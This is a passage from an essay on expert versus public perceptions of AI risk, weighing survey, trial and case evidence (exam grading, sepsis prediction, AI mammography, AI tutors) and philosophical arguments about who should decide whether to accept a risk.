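Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much one rating changes with another, to see how each group's overall verdict depended on perceived risk and benefit. On the −100 to +100 scale, their results amount to these two equations:

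- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Perceived benefit mattered more than perceived risk in both groups, about three times as much for the experts and twice as much for the public. In these equations, a 20-point increase in perceived risk corresponds to an overall verdict on AI that is about four points lower for experts and seven points lower for the public. But the equations compare different people at one moment, so they don't show how much a person's verdict would fall if they came to see AI as riskier.

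The public's overall verdict was more negative than the experts' because the two groups saw different amounts of risk and benefit. The different weights they gave to risk and benefit contributed almost nothing to the gap. If we put the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation, the result is about −20, the same as the public's actual verdict.

Brauner and colleagues found that members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. This fits the idea that the public relied more on a general feeling about AI, while the experts more often considered the same thing both useful and dangerous. When the researchers compared scenarios rather than people, however, they found that both groups tended to consider the riskier scenarios less useful, with almost identical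 correlations of −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public.

The study did not measure how much participants dreaded each scenario or how much control they thought they would have over it. The two groups judged risk and benefit differently, but the study can't show that dread or control was the reason.

### Researchers' own positions, and what other people miss

The risks AI researchers stress also vary with their own position. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses survey answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. But researchers and the public chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice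 was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

The researchers also described their greatest worry in their own words. Bias was the answer for 8% of women and 4% of men. Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) inevitable, 5% named extinction or loss of control, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of those who considered it inevitable named hype, compared with 10% of the others. About 2% of university researchers named environmental damage, while almost nobody in companies did. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

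No single worry attracted more than 11% of researchers, so these differences are between small minorities. They also don't show what causes what. A woman may notice bias because she has experienced it, or she may have chosen to study bias because she already cared about it. People with strong views may also be over-represented, since the response rate was only 7.6%.

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned other people's misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. A developer can worry about misuse without doubting her own work. Deployers might recognize this attitude, since a hospital can blame a software failure on the nurse who relied too much on the software, and the nurse can blame whoever set her patient load.

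The choice of experts matters as much as their employer or sex. The risk specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, if nobody adds new safeguards. A study that recruited its experts from this panel could easily have found them more worried than the public.

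Members of the public overlook some risks. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso tells the owner of a dog with diarrhoea that the dog is near death and recommends putting it down. In another, a user asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso gives an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number.

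Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as a developer improperly collecting or using people's data. The earlier rating studies suggest that people find unfamiliar and unobservable hazards more threatening, but people can only feel threatened by a hazard they know exists. For example, a patient will not dread her insurer's use of software to project the length of her stay if she has never heard of it.

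### One program, a manager and a worker

Workplace monitoring shows how these influences might combine. Suppose a call centre buys the tone-scoring software from the earlier example. The manager who chose it and an agent on the phones both know that 5% of the scores are wrong, but their situations are otherwise very different.

| | Manager who bought the software | Agent whose calls it scores |
|---|---|---|
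| Choice | Compared three products and picked one | Learned about it at a team meeting |
| Control | Can change the settings or cancel the contract | Can escape the scoring only by resigning |
| Information | Has the supplier's manual and every team's scores | Gets a weekly score with no explanation |
| Worst likely outcome | A wasted budget | A lost job |
| Main benefit | Less time spent listening to calls | Possibly a fairer review than a moody supervisor would give |

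The manager chose the software and faces limited downsides, while the agent had it imposed on her, and for her it has most of the features that raise dread and the sense of the unknown. The psychology predicts that she will rate it as riskier than the manager does, even though she accepts the 5% figure. Self-interest would lead to the same difference, because a wrong score harms her more.

The roles can also reverse. The same agent might pay for an app that analyses her voice while she practises for job interviews. If head office started scoring the manager's own meetings, the manager might object to the technology for reasons she had not considered before.

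Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested reactions to this kind of monitoring in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024). In one of their four experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined being monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous and more inclined to resist than those who imagined a human monitor. Both reactions were weaker when the researchers said the algorithm was meant to help employees improve rather than to evaluate them. The experiment supports the idea that purpose and autonomy matter, although the participants did not depend on the job they imagined.

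A call centre could test the role of control more directly by letting half its teams see the reason for each score, contest it and switch off scoring during a distressing call, while the other teams used the software as before. The software would produce wrong scores at the same rate for both groups. If objections fell only among the teams with more control, the error rate could not explain the change. However, some of the harm might have fallen too. An agent who can switch off scoring while comforting a bereaved customer is less likely to get an unfair score, and one who can contest a bad score is less likely to lose her bonus because of it.

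### How well the account holds up

The evidence that experts judge risks accurately while laypeople judge them emotionally is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Gene Rowe and George Wright, in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), reviewed nine studies that compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately, and little good evidence that expertise makes them judge risks differently. The experts often differed from the laypeople in sex, age and education, any of which could have produced the differences in judgment. Some experts also rated hazards far outside their fields.

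The 15 assessors in *Rating the Risks* included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, and none could have been an expert on all 30 hazards. Their ratings matched the death statistics very closely, but this may only mean that they knew the statistics and took the question to be about deaths. Rowe and Wright's review shows that the studies it covered were too poorly designed to establish whether experts and laypeople differ in accuracy.

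The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that dread, the unknown and similar characteristics explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' risk ratings. Earlier rating studies reported much higher figures because they averaged each hazard's ratings over many people before looking for patterns. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so the remaining variation is easier to explain.

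Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risk and benefit explained 55% of the variation in individual experts' overall verdicts on AI. When they averaged the same answers for each scenario, the figure rose to 92%. For the public it rose from 82% to 96%. A model based on averages may therefore be quite good at predicting which of a hospital's tools will worry patients most, but much worse at predicting which patients will worry.

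Sjöberg also suspected that people dread something partly because they think it is risky, which would make dread a poor explanation of why they think so. For example, someone who believes that an insurer's software will cut off her mother's care is likely to dread the software, but her dread may explain little about how she came to believe this.

### Mistakes and reasonable concerns

Some judgments of risk are plainly mistaken. People struggle to tell a one-in-ten-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance, although the second is 100 times as large. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, note that even scientists may not appreciate how much more they could achieve by tackling the larger risk. Such mistakes can misdirect effort. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials focus too much on rare, conspicuous disasters and too little on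 cars, diet and smoking, since most people who die early do not die in disasters. A school district could make a similar mistake if it spent its whole safety budget on preventing a chatbot scandal and never checked the essay software it uses every day.

But dread can also reflect facts that an average leaves out. Suppose one hospital program harms about ten patients every year, while another usually harms nobody but is expected to harm 1,000 at the same time about once a century. Both average ten a year. A hospital can treat ten extra patients over a year, but 1,000 in one night would overwhelm it, and many might die for lack of care. Patients may therefore fear the second program more even if they understand that the averages are equal.

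Control matters for similar reasons. People who can spot an error, correct it or leave are likely to suffer less harm, as with the agents who could contest their scores. Control can also be valuable in itself, and an adult may reasonably resent constant surveillance even if nothing bad ever comes of it.

Having control can also mislead people, which is a particular danger for deployers. In *It Won't Happen to Me* (1993), the psychologist Frank McKenna found that people thought they were less likely than average to have a car accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. Similarly, a manager who can switch off a program at any time may feel it is safe, even if she wouldn't learn about a serious error until weeks later.

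Asking people how often a system fails, and separately whether they find its use acceptable, helps to distinguish mistakes from reasonable concerns. Suppose a nurse believes that her hospital's software misses one infection in five, and an audit shows that it misses one in fifty. If she then drops her objection, it was based on her mistaken estimate. But she may accept the audit and still object because nobody on her ward can override the software, and more data on its accuracy won't address that concern.

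## Whose judgments have matched the outcomes

Where someone has measured the outcomes, neither deployers nor affected people have always been right. An audit can show, for example, whether a worried nurse or a confident manager better estimated how often a hospital's software misses infections, but few disputes about AI get an audit.

### What a fair test needs

To test anyone's judgment fairly, we need a prediction recorded in advance, a measured outcome, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the system.

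Without a comparison group, the results can be misleading. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, which 6,000 middle school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the frequent users may already have been keener on maths, and might have done just as well without Goblins.

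A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the system. Researchers can also publish their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome later. *AI-Powered Tutoring*, the public registration of a trial in Tennessee, specifies that the school grades that got the tutor would be chosen at random.

Such trials are rare in schools. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American schools.

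Even good trials seldom record what the students or patients expected. Evidence of what affected people predicted usually has to come from surveys, lawsuits or newspapers. These sources often cover people in a different country from the trial, which weakens most of the comparisons below.

Famous scandals are poor evidence of whose judgment is better, because they became famous by going wrong. Suppose 100 school districts each buy a system, and parents object in 60 of them. The system does serious harm in ten districts, including nine where parents had objected. A journalist who studies only those ten will conclude that parents are right nine times out of ten. But serious harm followed only nine of the 60 objections, or 15%. It also occurred in one of the 40 districts where nobody objected, or 2.5%. Harm was six times as likely where parents had objected, so the objections were informative,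 but most were false alarms.

Success stories have the opposite bias. Companies prefer to publicise trials that went well, and people rarely write about a good AI reading tutor that a district turned down after a protest.

### Exam grades, teachers' scores and sepsis alerts

Three well-known past failures come from this biased sample. None involved a chatbot, but each shows a different way an objection can turn out to be right.

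In 2020, during the pandemic, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to match each school's grades to its past results. For large classes, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. A gifted student at a school with poor past results could be marked down because of how other students had done years earlier.

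Days before the results came out, *The Guardian* reported that Huy Duong, the father of an A-level student, had calculated that the model would lower about 39% of teachers' grades. The model ended up lowering 39.1% of them. Students in small classes largely kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common. After four days of protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. Ofqual's head resigned. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, teachers decided the grades without the model.

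Duong had correctly predicted how many grades the model would lower, but not how many it would lower wrongly, which nobody can know because the students never sat the exams. The students had a good case that the model was unfair to individuals, but Ofqual had also been right to fear that teachers would be too generous. Once the teachers' grades stood, the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before.

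The Houston school district used software called EVAAS, from the company SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software estimated how much each teacher had added to students' test scores. Its calculations were secret, and teachers objected that they couldn't check whether their scores were right. The district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores.

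In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim that they couldn't verify their scores go forward, but rejected their broader claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The teachers were therefore right that they had no real chance to challenge an error, but the case didn't establish how often the scores were wrong.

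The sepsis case did produce an error rate. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for their records, supplied a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Epic reported in its materials that the model had an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5.

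Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those were false alarms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that nobody had detected the model's weakness in routine use.

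Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A different alert level would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the score of 0.63. The company released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

This case counts against the developer's estimate and against any hospital that accepted it unchecked. It is weak evidence about patients' judgment, because most patients never knew that a model was scoring them and so made no predictions. Researchers with access to the hospital's records found the problem.

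More recent evidence for objectors is less dramatic. The audit of pymetrics's hiring software found gaps between Black and white applicants that did not show in the pooled figures. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Barshay (2026) reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. It found that teachers' use of AI can undermine learning, and students rated the AI-assisted classes as less interesting, enjoyable and important. A school that measured only the hours its teachers saved would have judged the tool a success.

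### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people can be warier of AI than its harms justify comes from breast screening. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

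*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next one due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, taken from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

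| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 against 93. That overstates the result a little, because a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the top of the interval, 1.18, is just inside that limit.

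Screening with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused problems, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

*Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most of the women interviewed wanted radiologists to read their mammograms without any help from AI. If they feared that such help would make screening less accurate, MASAI is good evidence that they were mistaken, at least about a programme like Sweden's.

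Other women objected to AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed 518 patients at a Texas clinic, about 15% of those who came for screening. Only 4% would accept a reading by AI alone, while 71% wanted AI as a second reader. About 26% expected AI to be worse than a radiologist at finding cancer, 43% expected it to be the same and 15% better. A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so we can't use the trial to judge which of these patients were right about AI on its own. It does support the majority's preference for using both.

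Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, measured how strongly women held such preferences. They asked 802 Australians to choose repeatedly between two imaginary screening programmes that differed in the role of the AI, its accuracy, its owner and the wait for results. They used these choices to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered a programme's score. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI lowered the score by 0.30, and each extra day of waiting lowered it by 0.03, so women would accept the replacement if their results came ten days sooner.

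The women were much more reluctant to let AI pick out very low-risk mammograms that no specialist would then read. In exchange, they would want results 21 days sooner, which no programme could offer because the current wait is only about two weeks. The researchers call this use of AI "triage". MASAI is also described as triage, but a radiologist still read every image there, so a hospital that cited it would not address these women's concern about mammograms going unread by a specialist.

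The women also disagreed among themselves. About 40% cared mostly about accuracy and had few strong views on the AI's role, 42% were strongly against AI, and the other 18% had concerns about it.

Pearce and colleagues estimated that introducing AI against women's preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. A drop that large would cancel the extra detection in MASAI. If AI-supported reading finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened but 22% of women stay away, it finds about 5.0 per 1,000 invited, the same as standard reading finds when everyone attends. This assumes that the women who stay away have an average risk. A health service could therefore be right that AI finds more cancers per woman screened and still do harm by ignoring what women think of it.

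The 22% is a forecast from hypothetical choices, though, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. Pearce and colleagues note that few women had dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. Attitudes also vary between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study in which women strongly supported AI, even when it worked alone. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were willing to have AI introduced without their explicit consent if health professionals judged it at least as good as the existing process. The evidence from MASAI supports that trust.

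### AI tutors and the fear of lost thinking

Many parents and teachers expect AI to make students think less. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reports that New York City blocked AI for about 600,000 students up to eighth grade and Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. In a poll the article cites, 54% of teachers said AI makes critical thinking skills harder to build, and 55% said students mostly use it as a shortcut to avoid work.

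A trial in Sierra Leone found a substantial benefit instead. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Fab AI tested a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used it for eight weeks. Their teachers planned lessons in which pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the teachers then led a class discussion.

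Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google says the gain equals more than a year of typical progress, but this partly reflects how little students in poorer countries learn in a year.

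Students were mainly seeking direct answers, the shortcut teachers fear, in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. But stronger students gained more, with the benefit growing by about 0.2 for each additional standard deviation in starting score. If that pattern holds across the whole range, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, while one who started one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. A parent who heard about the trial's success could therefore still reasonably doubt that the tutor would help their struggling child.

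Google ran this trial of its own product, although an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Google was also wrong to expect that few students would use the tutor as much as it had asked, since 69% did. Nobody recorded what the students or their parents had expected. The trial therefore shows only that a blanket ban like New York's could deprive some students of a real gain, not that Sierra Leonean families were too wary.

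Two trials in higher education also found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those who used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain remained a week later. The quality of their essays, used as a measure of higher-order skills, changed little. This is some evidence against the fear that AI weakens critical thinking, but the study covered only one session, so it can't show the effects of years of daily use.

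*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved students' performance in supervised exams but did not change the students' course evaluations. A university that judged the tools by student satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

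### Two contested results

An AI tutor tested in Tennessee had much smaller benefits than enthusiasts had promised. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched the tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023, amid predictions that such tools would transform education. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test in 18 middle schools, during daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. Students in the grades that got Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, at about $15 per student.

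The gain was about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without the AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. LA School Report describes even lighter use of another AI tutor. Schools expected students to use it for an hour a week, but students used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

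In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers the estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for students who took part for a full year. As the organisation's founder, he has a stake in the larger number, but it is reasonable to ask what the program does for students who stay in it. The estimate doesn't show that the AI caused the gain. His organisation's leaders had already acknowledged that for most students the tutor was "a non-event". That is a poor result for the optimists, but scores went up, so it doesn't prove the pessimists right either.

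The University of Maryland got a much worse result. Its provost asked for a trial of the university's own AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without it. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 and the evidence for it was weaker. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

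However, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to produce that average. A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such a large effect isn't believable with so little use.

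The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for example if instructors changed how they taught. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were so few instructors that a handful of strict graders in the AI group could account for much of it. The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant answered questions directly by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release. That seems sensible, since the trial gave no sign that students would lose much by waiting.

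The fear that AI weakens thinking has more support when students can ask it for answers. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

None of these trials measured critical thinking over several years, which is what many parents worry about, so they can't show whether the growing worry RAND found among students is justified.

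### Young workers

American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, mostly through reduced hiring, while employees expected a small increase. The three years aren't over, but studies of young workers provide an early check on these predictions.

In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find the same damage across the whole workforce. In France, the central bank's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

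Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was holding it down.

The three studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. The American study measures how many young people have jobs, and the French one measures how many get permanent contracts. Nobody randomly assigned AI to occupations, so higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could have hurt the same occupations at the same time.

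If AI is responsible for the American and French gaps, the executives were right about how the cuts would happen, and current employees who expected to keep their jobs could be right too. Workers who told pollsters that AI would eliminate jobs would be partly right, but the evidence doesn't yet show the general job losses many of them fear.

### A pattern by type of harm

These cases are too few and too varied to show how accurate either side's judgments are overall, but they suggest that each side judges some harms better than others.

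Affected people's judgments were most accurate about whether a system treated them fairly as individuals and let them challenge its decisions. Houston's teachers knew without a statistical study that they couldn't check their scores, and English students could see that the model had overridden the judgment of teachers who knew them. Deployers had the same facts but gave them less weight.

In health care, experience alone was a poor guide for both patients and clinicians. A woman can't tell from her own mammogram whether AI makes screening more accurate, and doctors and nurses who saw sepsis alerts every day didn't work out how often the model behind them failed. Researchers answered both questions by following thousands of patients.

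Both sides tended to judge the technology itself, but how much students learned depended on how they used it. Khanmigo's supporters assumed that students would ask it for help, and many critics assume that students will ask for the answers. In Tennessee most students did little of either, while in Sierra Leone teachers built the tutor into their lessons and students learned more. A district choosing a tutor would therefore learn more from trying it in its own classrooms for a term than from either side's forecast.

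People can accurately predict what will happen to their own jobs and still miss the harm to others. A firm's managers and staff may correctly expect to keep their jobs, while a graduate the firm would otherwise have hired is still looking for work.

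## Arguments about whose judgment should count

Measuring outcomes can show who judged a risk correctly, but not who should decide whether to take it. People usually argue that the decision should go to those who are skilled at estimating the risk, are exposed to it, have interests at stake, know the setting, or are responsible for the result. These five arguments often favour different people.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing a serious infection. It would cover 10,000 patients a year, including 200 with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that makes infections more dangerous. These patients' blood tests look abnormal even when they are well, so the software would constantly raise alarms about them. Nurses would learn to ignore the alarms, and some real infections would go untreated for hours.

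| | Patients | Deaths a year without the software | Deaths a year with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 200 | 8 (4%) | 12 (6%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 392 (4%) | 343 (3.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 355 |

Everyone accepts these figures. The managers want the software because it would prevent a net 45 deaths a year. Most of the sickle cell patients oppose it. For now, suppose the hospital must use it for all patients or none.

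### Deciding by expertise

The argument for leaving the decision to experts has three premises:

1. The best decision about a risk is the one whose total benefits exceed its total harms by the most.
2. Experts estimate those benefits and harms more accurately than the people exposed.
3. Whoever estimates them most accurately should decide.
4. So experts should decide.

The best-known defence of a similar view is Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to Kahan's summary in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Sunstein thinks ordinary people misjudge dangers in predictable ways, for example by relying on whatever examples come easily to mind. He would therefore give regulatory power to experts who are insulated from politics and use cost-benefit analysis.

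Sunstein also denies that refusing a technology is automatically the cautious choice. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he writes that "every step, including inaction, creates a risk". If the hospital rejects the software to protect the 200, 49 patients a year will die whom the software would have saved. Nobody can name these patients in advance, so no association campaigns for them.

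The second premise needs more support than a list of public mistakes. *Risk and Reason*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Sunstein, objects that Sunstein must also show that the cost-benefit experts are right. Studies comparing experts with laypeople have found little evidence that experts are more accurate in general. But the premise is plausible when the task is to count deaths in a hospital. A sickle cell patient might suspect that the software serves her badly, but she couldn't tell from her own experience that it raises her risk of death from 4% to 6%.

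In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil dispute the idea that being better at estimating risks qualifies experts to decide what to do about them. They argue that many fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's values, including their idea of a good society. Kahan grants that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but says they have "no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

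In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that culture affects fear through ordinary errors of reasoning, such as picking up an unfounded fear from other people. He argued that government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that cultural values pervade experts' assessments too. If they are right, handing a decision to experts doesn't take values out of it.

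The sickle cell patients accept the figures, so they have made no factual mistake, whoever is right about the psychology. A statistician can tell the hospital that if it goes ahead, four more of them and 49 fewer other patients will die. To conclude that it should go ahead, she has to assume the first premise, that only the total matters. She may be right, but her training gives her no special authority on that question.

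Officials need not act on every value the public holds. Kahan himself points out that public attitudes to risk can be unjust. If other patients wanted the hospital to flag suspected drug users mainly because they disapprove of them, that wish would express a value, but the hospital should still ignore it. Kahan also suggests that the dry language of cost-benefit analysis may help a society by keeping cultural conflict out of its laws, though he is ambivalent about this.

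### Deciding by exposure and consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it matters how risks and benefits are distributed, not only what they add up to. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh its health risks. The neighbours bear all the health risks and get only a small share of the benefits. Under standard risk analysis, the factory would be acceptable. Hansson thinks the analyst should ask whether it is acceptable to expose a particular neighbour, whom he calls Ms Smith, to the risk, rather than whether the risk is acceptable in itself.

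Hansson also finds an inconsistency in how economists and risk analysts treat people. Mainstream economics doesn't let a large gain to a poor person justify taking money from a rich one who objects. Yet risk analysis lets the rich person expose the poor one to danger if the rich person gains enough. His own view gives us this argument:

1. Everyone has a right not to have other people expose her to a risk of harm, though strong enough reasons can override it.
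2. Except in unusual cases, a benefit to other people is not a strong enough reason.
3. So whoever exposes a person to a risk must be able to justify it to that person.

The right not to be put at risk without consent must sometimes give way for ordinary life to continue. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that if every risk needed everyone's consent, any resident could forbid anyone else to drive in her town. But a rule that ignores small probabilities would be hard to defend. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that many people think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, and they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain. It is unclear why a small chance of a large harm should be treated differently.

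Hansson's solution is a fair exchange of risks. One resident may endanger another by driving because the other may do the same in return, and both gain from having cars. More generally, Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

The hospital could try this defence by pointing to its specialist sickle cell clinic. If the clinic saves ten of the 200 patients a year and the software kills four, the patients as a group are better off with both than with neither. But they already have the clinic, so the hospital would be using an existing benefit to justify a new harm.

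In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. One person can have all three roles, as when a patient chooses an operation for herself. The sickle cell patients are exposed to the added risk but don't benefit from the software or decide whether to use it. The managers decide, and may also benefit if fewer deaths improve the hospital's reputation. This gives the patients a good reason to want someone with less to gain to check the decision, though it doesn't prove that the managers are wrong.

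Contractualist philosophers have tried to say more exactly what justifying a risk to someone involves. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People object to principles on their own behalf, so many small benefits to others can't simply be added up to outweigh one person's grave loss.

When an act creates a risk, contractualists have to decide which objections to compare. *Ex ante* contractualists compare each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while *ex post* contractualists compare the outcomes themselves and, as Zameska explains, do not discount them for being unlikely.

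An example by the philosopher Johann Frick, which Rüger discusses, shows the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The risky vaccine would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of being unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If a tiny risk of death is better than a certain limp, the risky vaccine gives every child better prospects, so an ex ante contractualist would allow it. But about 1,000 children would die, and ex post, each death is a far stronger objection than a limp.

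Now suppose doctors know from a genetic test which 1,000 children the risky vaccine won't protect. Those children face certain death, so they can object even ex ante. The same number of children die, but the ex ante verdict changes because the victims are known. Rüger finds this priority for identified lives troubling and thinks contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view instead.

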